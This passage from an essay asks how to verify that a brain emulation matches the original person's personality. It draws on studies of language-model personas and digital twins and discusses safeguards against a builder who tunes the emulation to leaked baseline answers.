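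Models trained on narcissism items scored higher on Machiavellianism (3.81) than on narcissism (3.69), and models trained on psychopathy items also scored higher on Machiavellianism than on psychopathy. A builder that adjusted an emulation to fit one trait might similarly shift others. The other Big Five scores would reveal some of these shifts, but not damage to abilities the questionnaire doesn't measure, such as the language models' ability to follow instructions, which the training damaged.

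### Whether training reaches further than prompting

The two experiments are not enough to conclude that prompting changes what a model says about itself and training changes what it does. Lulla and colleagues did not report prompting the same models for comparison. The training may also have seemed to have more effect on behavior partly because its tests were closer to the material. An item about manipulating people is close in subject to a game about lying to them, while a description of an agreeable character has much less to do with whether a model changes its mind about a moral dilemma.

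Detailed enough prompts can also change a model's choices. In *Measure what Matters*, Yost, Jain and colleagues (2025) wrote prompts describing imaginary police officers, including their background, manner of speaking and style of policing. Models playing these officers read scenarios from police work and chose among six plausible actions, each reflecting a different trait. Their choices were stable over repeated runs. Trait scores calculated from these choices correlated with the models' results on separate tests of truthfulness and emotional understanding, more strongly than scores from an ordinary personality questionnaire did.

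This is evidence against the view that a prompt changes only how a model describes itself. However, most of the results come from one small model, and choosing an action from a list is closer to filling in a questionnaire than to policing. The tests of truthfulness and emotional understanding also consist of written questions.

Popa and colleagues also measured traits through choices in everyday situations, about a thousand for each trait. Besides the job at a treatment centre, they described a senior post that required decisions that would hurt employees. Most models then chose more manipulative and self-important actions without being told to. When the researchers asked for a ruthless profile, the share of such choices rose by more than 70 percentage points in most models. Describing a court assessment generally had a smaller effect than describing a job.

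A prompt can therefore greatly change a model's choices when it asks for exactly what the test measures. Together, the experiments suggest that prompting or training a model affects behaviour that resembles the prompt or the training items, and that the effect weakens as the resemblance does. Training may affect a wider range of behaviour than prompting, but nobody has shown this by training and prompting the same models and giving them the same tests.

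Popa and colleagues also found that a model's profile can depend on the apparent purpose of the questions. If a builder adjusted an emulation until it matched during an official check, the match might not hold when the emulation talked to its family. A tester could look for this by repeating some questions in a casual setting.

### Copying one particular person

Making a model more agreeable in general is easier than making it match a specific person. Researchers call a model that answers on behalf of a specific person a *digital twin*. In *Large Language Models as Digital Twins*, Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues (2026) gave four models the Big Five scores of real Facebook users and asked them to fill in the 60-item BFI-2 to match those scores. Only GPT-4 did this convincingly, mainly for extraversion and neuroticism. The three smaller models often handled ordinary profiles but gave answers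 closer to average when a person's scores were unusually high or low.

This is weak evidence that fitting a profile is hard, because the models could not check their scores and try again. GPT-4 also dates from 2023, and newer models would probably do better. The experiment shows that a model can fail to express a personality even when given an exact description, which is a different problem from the one a builder faces. Di Cursi and colleagues did not test whether GPT-4's behaviour also fitted the profile.

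They also asked the models to work out 125 users' personalities from their posts. On openness, GPT-4 was wrong by 0.50 points on average, compared with 0.68 for a score drawn at random from a large population. But it was wrong by about 1.1 points for the least open quarter of users and only 0.2 for the most open quarter, apparently because it rated nearly everyone as open. When it had no posts to read, its average error was still only 0.58, so a model can have a low average error even if it has learned little about the individual.

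In *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, Zhang and Ma (2026) gave models much more information about each person. They built digital twins from data on 2,058 Americans who had answered more than 500 questions about themselves. The twins then predicted the same people's answers to 17 further tasks and were right 68% to 72% of the time, depending on the model.

Zhang and Ma compared the twins with the people in two ways. A *profile correlation* shows whether one person's twin gives high and low answers to the same questions as that person. An *item-level correlation* shows whether the people who gave high answers to a particular question have twins that also did. The profile correlations were medium to large. Most of the item-level correlations were below .30, and for about half the tasks they were no better than a random baseline.

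A twin can get a good profile correlation without any information about the person. Suppose almost everyone agrees that they care about their family and disagrees that they enjoy arguments. A twin that always gives the average person's answers will then correlate well with nearly anybody, but its item-level correlation will be zero because it answers every question the same way for everyone. If a tester used a profile correlation to compare an emulation's sixty answers with the baseline, a typical mind could score well. Subtracting the average person's answer to each item first would largely prevent this.

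The twins were also too rational. Zhang and Ma looked for 16 effects, mostly well-known biases, that had appeared in the human data, and the models reproduced between five and 11 of them. People tend to give a higher estimate of the number of African countries after seeing a high number than after seeing a low one, but most of the twins gave the correct answer, 54. In a scenario that tests whether people prefer harm from doing nothing to harm from acting, about 45% of people typically refuse a vaccine. For five of the models, between 0.2% and 9.4% of the twins refused.

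An accurate emulation of a person's brain should also reproduce the person's ignorance and bad habits of reasoning. If a builder used a language model to fill gaps in a poor scan, these might be among the first things to disappear, and a sixty-question personality questionnaire would be unlikely to reveal the loss.

More relevant information helped the twins predict people's Big Five answers. Demographic details were of limited use, while answers that earlier research had linked to the Big Five worked almost as well as all the information the researchers had. But individual items related to the traits slightly differently in the twins than in the people, especially for openness.

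*When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (Wang, Hunt and colleagues, 2026) found the same weakness in digital twins used to reconstruct 12 behavioural studies. The twins could reproduce average human effects but gave little information about which people differed from the average. The researchers point out that randomly shuffling the twins' answers among the people would not change any of the averages. The averages can therefore be accurate even if every twin is matched to the wrong person.

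They also give a more favourable figure from earlier work. Digital twins built from the same 500-question survey had reached 71.7% accuracy, about 88% of the accuracy with which people's own earlier answers predicted their later ones. Both percentages include credit for correct answers to the many questions that most people answer the same way, so they may make the twins seem closer to human consistency than they are.

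### Signs that a model made up the answers

A model given only a person's overall score has to invent the answers that add up to it. *The Average Patient* (2026) examined such answers from 17 models that played psychiatric patients. One of the questionnaires covers nine symptoms of depression, each scored from 0 ("not at all") to 3 ("nearly every day"). A total of 18 could mean a 2 for every symptom, or a 3 for six symptoms and a 0 for the other three. The models' answers were much closer to the first pattern than real people's were.

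The researchers compared simulated and real respondents with the same total scores, from 15 to 24. The models answered "not at all" at most 4.5% of the time, compared with 10% to 15% for real people. The models reported all of the first eight symptoms in at least 99% of cases, while about half of the real people did. Answer sheets from two real people differed three to nine times as much as two from the same model.

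A simple classifier could tell simulated patients from real ones by their individual answers. Given one simulated and one real answer sheet with matching totals, it identified the simulated one 68% to 86% of the time, depending on the model. Guessing would be right 50% of the time, and the same method scored 56% when it compared two samples of real people.

People who faked did not show this pattern. In a separate study, researchers had told uninjured students to feign an injury for money and fill in a questionnaire about trauma symptoms. These students answered "not at all" 90% as often as genuinely injured students with the same total scores, while no model playing an injured student did so more than 37% as often. The classifier separated 16 of the 17 models from the genuinely injured students but could not detect the human fakers. The groups were small, so it may have missed a modest difference.

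An emulation might show a similar pattern if its builder had only the person's trait scores. Someone who is very reliable but very untidy might answer the conscientiousness items with six 5s and six 2s. An emulation that gave six 4s and six 3s would match the score but lose most of the contrast between the person's reliability and untidiness. Similarly even answers might also reveal that a chatbot had filled in the baseline for the person, although these results concern symptoms and would need checking on a personality questionnaire.

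This sign weakens as the builder gets more information. Showing the models five real answer sheets as examples raised the variation in their answers to 31–57% of the real level. In simulated interviews, giving each model one real person's symptoms to portray restored half to two-thirds of the variation. A builder with all sixty baseline answers could reproduce the person's uneven pattern exactly.

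### How much a fitted profile fixes

The experiments do not show how an emulation would respond to fitting, but they make it unsafe to assume that the rest of its personality would change to match its new answers. The agreeable prompts barely changed behaviour, while the Dark Triad training changed traits it did not target. Either could happen to an emulation, and a tester who saw only five matching scores could not tell which had happened.

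In the better case, fitting the emulation to a higher conscientiousness score would also make it more conscientious in daily life, as a client might hope. Most of its behaviour would still be undetermined. If a trait correlates at .20 with a particular act, knowing someone's exact trait score reduces the uncertainty about that act, measured as a standard deviation, by only 2%. At .40, the level Kocielnik and colleagues found for specific intentions, the reduction is 8%. An emulation could have the right conscientiousness score and still differ from the person in whether it pays bills on time, keeps secrets or visits its mother.

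A brain scan would limit these differences, because the builder would start from the person instead of having to invent one. The fewer changes the builder made after the scan, the less worrying the language-model results should be, so a record of those changes would help the tester more than a closer match on the same sixty questions.

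## Keeping questions back and asking people who know the person

A builder can directly tune an emulation only to answers the builder has seen. It is safest to show the builder none of the baseline, but it may need some of the person's answers to check its own work. In that case, someone can split the baseline before building starts, give the builder one part and seal the rest. Researchers do something similar when they hold back recorded neural activity to test a brain model.

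### Sealing part of the baseline

The sealed part needs a custodian who gains nothing if the emulation passes, which rules out the builder's company and probably the relatives. The custodian should keep the questions secret as well as the answers, because a builder who knew the questions could prepare the emulation for them.

To show later that nobody has altered the file, the custodian can publish a *hash*, a short code calculated from the file that would almost certainly change if even one answer did. The file should also contain a long random number. Without it, the builder could guess sets of answers and check each guess against the published hash.

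Before anyone opens the sealed part, the tester should write down the tolerance for each score and how many scores must match. The tester would be tempted to widen the tolerance afterwards if a family was waiting for good news.

The emulation should then take the test only once. If each altered version has a 9% chance of passing and the builder can submit ten different versions, there is about a 60% chance that at least one passes, even if the builder learns nothing from the failures. The builder probably would learn something, since each failure rules out some possible answers.

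The tester should retire the questions after the test, because the emulation will remember them and the result may reveal some of the answers. A person who answered 300 questions has left enough for five tests of 60, and after their death nobody can add more. So it makes sense to seal the questions in separate sets. One could be used for a retest if a faithful emulation fails by chance, and another could be used years later to check whether the emulation has changed.

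### What employers know about leaked questions

Employers also have to protect a limited supply of questions. Do (2010), in *Test Coaching on Assessments of Cognitive Constructs*, explains that job applicants don't pay to be tested, so employers have less money for new questions and often use only a few versions of a test. Questions leak from richer testing programmes too. The test-preparation company Kaplan used 20 test-takers to reconstruct a significant part of the computerised GRE, a graduate admissions exam.

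In Do's own experiment, which used ability tests, people who had casually learned about the questions from earlier test-takers scored higher than a control group by a small to moderate amount. Such help is unreliable because test-takers also pass on wrong answers. A builder with a leaked baseline file would have the exact answers, so the danger is probably greater than in the experiment.

Insiders can leak test questions. Waugh, Walion and colleagues (2019), in *Summary of Literature Review of Item Exposure, Test Security, and Forensics*, report that the Los Angeles Sheriff's Department moved its promotion test to a separate server that only the test developers could use. The average score fell by 1.5 to 2 standard deviations and stayed there. The department also introduced other controls, so the server may not explain the whole fall, but such a large change suggests many candidates had seen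 the questions.

In Jefferson County, Alabama, a few of the experts who worked on a fire department's promotion exam leaked it despite security measures. The department switched to experts from other states and asked them about their ties to local firefighters, and then scores fell there too. Whoever holds the sealed answers should likewise be asked about their ties to the emulation's builder.

Waugh and colleagues also describe ways to detect leaks, such as comparing how well someone does on questions that may have leaked with how well they do on questions that are still secure. A faithful emulation should match the released and sealed parts of the baseline about equally well, so a much closer match on the released part suggests that the emulation was fitted to it. The comparison fails if the sealed part has also leaked.

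Some testing programmes put deliberate mistakes in the answer key and watch for candidates who repeat them. A custodian could similarly change six of the person's answers in the copy released to the builder. Suppose a faithful emulation gives each changed answer 15% of the time, through ordinary inconsistency, and an emulation fitted to the released copy gives it 90% of the time. A tester who flags any emulation that gives at least four of the six changed answers would catch 98% of the fitted emulations and wrongly flag fewer than 1% of the faithful ones.

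But the false answers could also mislead a builder that was honestly using the released part to correct a poor scan. And a builder that understood the person well might spot them, just as strong candidates can notice mistakes in a stolen answer key.

### Why more questions of the same kind add little

If half the BFI-2 questions for each trait are released and the rest are sealed, a builder that fits the released half will get much of the sealed half right too. If sealed and released scores correlate at r, the released scores account for r² of the variance in the sealed ones, and only 1 − r² is new. That new share is 19% at a correlation of .9 and 91% at .3.

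Some of the new variance is noise. Soto and John's alpha of .88 for conscientiousness implies that two halves of the scale would correlate at about .79, so 38% of the variance in the sealed half would be new, meaning that the other half doesn't explain it. But 21% of the sealed half's variance is noise, so only about 17% is both new and informative about the person.

The correlation between sealed and released scores can greatly affect how useful a test is. Suppose the sealed part gives five scores that are unrelated to each other. The person and the emulation each answer four times, and the emulation passes if at least four scores are within 0.3 points of the person's. With the SD and reliability used earlier, a faithful emulation would pass about 94% of the time. Suppose another builder knows only the released scores and sets each of the emulation's sealed scores to the best prediction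 from them. That emulation would pass 63% of the time if sealed and released scores correlate at .9, but only 9% of the time if they correlate at .3. If an emulation is equally likely to be of either kind before the test, a pass would raise the probability that it is faithful from 50% to 60% with a correlation of .9, and to 92% with a correlation of .3.

The sealed part should therefore cover things the released part doesn't predict. The person also has to answer its questions consistently, because random answers would be unpredictable too. To find suitable questions, a test-maker could ask a few thousand people a large set of questions twice, train a program to predict their answers from the released part, and keep the questions that the program gets wrong but people answer the same way both times.

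Bainbridge warned against a "lowest common denominator fallacy", in which researchers concentrate on characteristics that all people share and miss what makes one person distinctive. He suggested that people spend a few days at a retreat recording the core of their personality, including video of how they speak and move, and add more questionnaires and written memories at home. A sealed set of questions could draw on this material and ask, for example, which old friend the person would call if they were in trouble, how they would divide an inheritance between two quarrelling children, or how they would repair a bicycle.

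### What friends and relatives add

People who know the person can rate them on the same questionnaire. Connelly and Ones (2010), in *An Other Perspective on Personality*, ran three meta-analyses covering 44,178 people rated by others. The correlation between a single rater's scores and the person's own ranged from .29 for agreeableness to .41 for extraversion, and it depended heavily on who the rater was.

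| Rater | Conscientiousness | Emotional stability |
|---|---|---|
| Family member | .42 | .43 |
| Friend | .38 | .33 |
| Work colleague | .18 | .14 |
| Stranger | .13 | .08 |

Colleagues agreed with a person's self-ratings only slightly more than strangers did, even though colleagues may see the person every day. Closeness seems to matter more than frequent contact. Spouses agreed with the person's self-ratings more than parents did, and Connelly and Ones suggest that parents may still be thinking of the child they raised.

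*The Convergence of Self and Informant Reports in a Large Online Sample* found much stronger agreement for 921 people, from .63 to .72 for four of the Big Five traits and .42 for openness. The participants volunteered and may have picked raters who knew them especially well.

Other people's ratings can add information because they only partly agree with the person's own answers. But raters also disagree with each other. Two friends' ratings of someone's conscientiousness correlate at only .37, so one friend's rating is a poor baseline. Averaging the ratings of seven friends raises the reliability to about .80. That average would correlate at about .56 with the person's self-rating. About 69% of the variance in the average would not be shared with the self-rating, including the 20% of the variance that reflects disagreement between the friends.

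Other people's ratings seem to contain real information that self-ratings lack. Connelly and Ones found that other people's ratings of conscientiousness correlated at .29 with job performance, compared with .20 for self-ratings. Using both raised the correlation only to .31, so self-ratings added little. The .29 figure comes from only seven samples with 1,190 people, and most of the raters were colleagues, who had seen the person at work. But *A narrower scope or a clearer lens for personality?* found the same advantage among 97 people even when the raters knew them only outside work.

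Later work also found that self-ratings capture some things that other people miss. Oltmanns, Ruggero and colleagues, in *The Role of Personality in the Mental and Physical Health*, studied 283 people who had responded to the World Trade Center attack. Each chose someone who knew them well, usually a spouse, to rate them. These ratings predicted body mass index and daily step count better than the responders' own ratings did, but only the self-ratings were uniquely related to stressful events and everyday functioning. A tester should therefore use both kinds of rating.

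### How raters distort

Leising, Erbs and Fritz (2010), in *The letter of recommendation effect in informant ratings of personality*, point out that in most studies the people being rated recruit their own raters, who tend to like them and may describe them too favourably. If the person chooses all the raters for a baseline, the ratings may be as flattering as the person's own answers. The paper distinguishes liking someone from knowing them, and the custodian could add raters who know the person well but are less fond of them, such as a former business partner.

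Subtracting a fixed amount from self-ratings to correct for flattery would be a mistake. In Oltmanns and colleagues' study, the raters described the responders less favourably than the responders described themselves, by 0.24 to 0.49 SD depending on the trait, but in other research the two kinds of rating usually average about the same.

Some raters are also generous or harsh about everyone. *What Is the Structure of Perceiver Effects?* (Rau, Carlson and colleagues, 2021) describes these tendencies as partly a bias in how people answer, but also as stable differences between raters. If a harsh rater gives the person 3.0 for conscientiousness and a generous one gives the emulation 4.0, even an accurate emulation may seem to have changed. If the same rater scores both, most of this bias cancels out.

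### Rating the person and the emulation

Before anyone starts building the emulation, seven or more acquaintances could privately rate the person on the 60 BFI-2 items, reworded to describe someone else. The custodian would seal these ratings along with the person's own answers. Later, the same acquaintances would spend time with the emulation and rate it on the same items, without seeing their earlier ratings or discussing the emulation with each other.

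The tester also needs to know how much a rater's opinion varies when nothing has changed. Connelly and Ones' data imply that when a rater scores the same person's conscientiousness twice within a year, the two scores correlate at about .81. If scores have an SD of 0.6 points, the difference between a rater's two scores has an SD of about 0.37. For the average of seven raters, this falls to about 0.14, assuming their errors are independent. A drop of 0.3 points in the average would be about twice the ordinary variation, so it would deserve investigation.

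The raters would need more than a short text chat. Connelly and Ones looked at how well strangers agreed with each other when judging someone's conscientiousness. The correlation between their ratings was .13 when they had only text or electronic messages, .35 when they could watch and hear the person, and .33 when they saw personal objects or spaces such as a bedroom. An emulation should therefore have a voice, tasks to share with the raters and perhaps a virtual room that it can keep tidy or messy.

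The raters might need weeks or months. Connelly and Ones describe a study of new roommates whose ratings, after two weeks, agreed only modestly with self-ratings on every trait except conscientiousness. After 15 weeks, they agreed about as well as ratings by friends or relatives. People who already know the person may notice differences sooner. However, *Four types of change and self‐other agreement on change in personality traits* reports that studies following both self-ratings and other people's ratings over time are rare and have inconsistent results, so nobody knows how reliably friends would notice a modest alteration.

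The raters would also know they were rating an emulation. A grieving wife might want it to pass, while a son who would lose his inheritance might want it to fail. Both might remember their earlier ratings. A builder could also make the emulation more likeable to get better ratings, but a match requires the same ratings as before, including low ones for tidiness or patience. If the ratings improved on every desirable trait, the tester should suspect that the raters were responding to charm or that the personality really had changed.

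### What the builder can learn from the scan

Sealing questions works best against a builder that fits an emulation to answers it has been given, and less well if the builder can predict the person's other answers. The scan records much of what produced the person's answers, so a builder able to make an emulation from it may also be able to work out how the person would answer a question the builder has never seen. If the person completed the baseline before the scan, the scan may also contain memories of the sealed questions.

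AI systems can already make some predictions of this kind from much less information. Wang and colleagues cite earlier work in which AI agents based on interviews and surveys of 1,052 people predicted those people's answers to a large social survey. The agents matched people's answers 86% as accurately as the people matched their own when they answered a second time. As with the digital twins, some of this accuracy comes from questions that most people answer the same way, so sealed questions should be ones on which people disagree. But a builder with a detailed scan might be able to predict those answers too.

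Choosing unfamiliar topics won't solve this problem. The released *scores* leave 91% of the variance unexplained, but a scan could explain much of it. If the builder can predict all the sealed answers and has a reason to deliver an altered emulation that gives them, a match is about as uninformative as it would be if the builder had seen the answers.

Acquaintances' ratings are somewhat better protected, because they depend partly on what other people think of the person. But the scan may show how those people treated and described the person, so a capable builder might predict their ratings as well.

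Sealed questions can still expose a builder that works from a poor scan or simply tunes the released answers. To guard against a more capable builder, someone has to control what it does with the scan. A separate organisation could hold the scan and log every use of it, or a second builder could make an independent emulation for comparison. Both options are expensive, and a second emulation would be another person whom somebody would have to care for.

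| Safeguard | What it protects against | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Recording the baseline early and privately, mostly with forced-choice questions | Faking by the person | Sincere mistakes, and change before the scan |
| Sealing part of the baseline before building starts | Fitting to known answers | Answers the builder can predict |
| Using an independent custodian and publishing a hash | Leaks by interested parties, and later changes to the file | A dishonest custodian, and memories in the scan |
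| Fixing the tolerances in advance | Moving the pass mark to suit the result | Badly chosen tolerances |
| Testing once and retiring the questions | Repeated attempts, and learning from earlier tests | Chance failures, and running out of questions |
| Planting false answers in the released part | Undetected copying of the released answers | A builder that spots them, and harm to honest corrections of the scan |
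| Sealing content that the released part doesn't predict | Passing by fitting the released scores | Predictions from the scan |
| Collecting ratings from several acquaintances | Relying only on the person's view of themselves | Shared liking or dislike, and habits nobody has seen |
| Having the same acquaintances rate the emulation | Differences between harsh and generous raters | Grief, self-interest, memory of earlier ratings, and small changes |
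| Controlling and logging use of the scan | Undisclosed fitting and alteration | Tampering with the log, and changes that inspectors don't understand |
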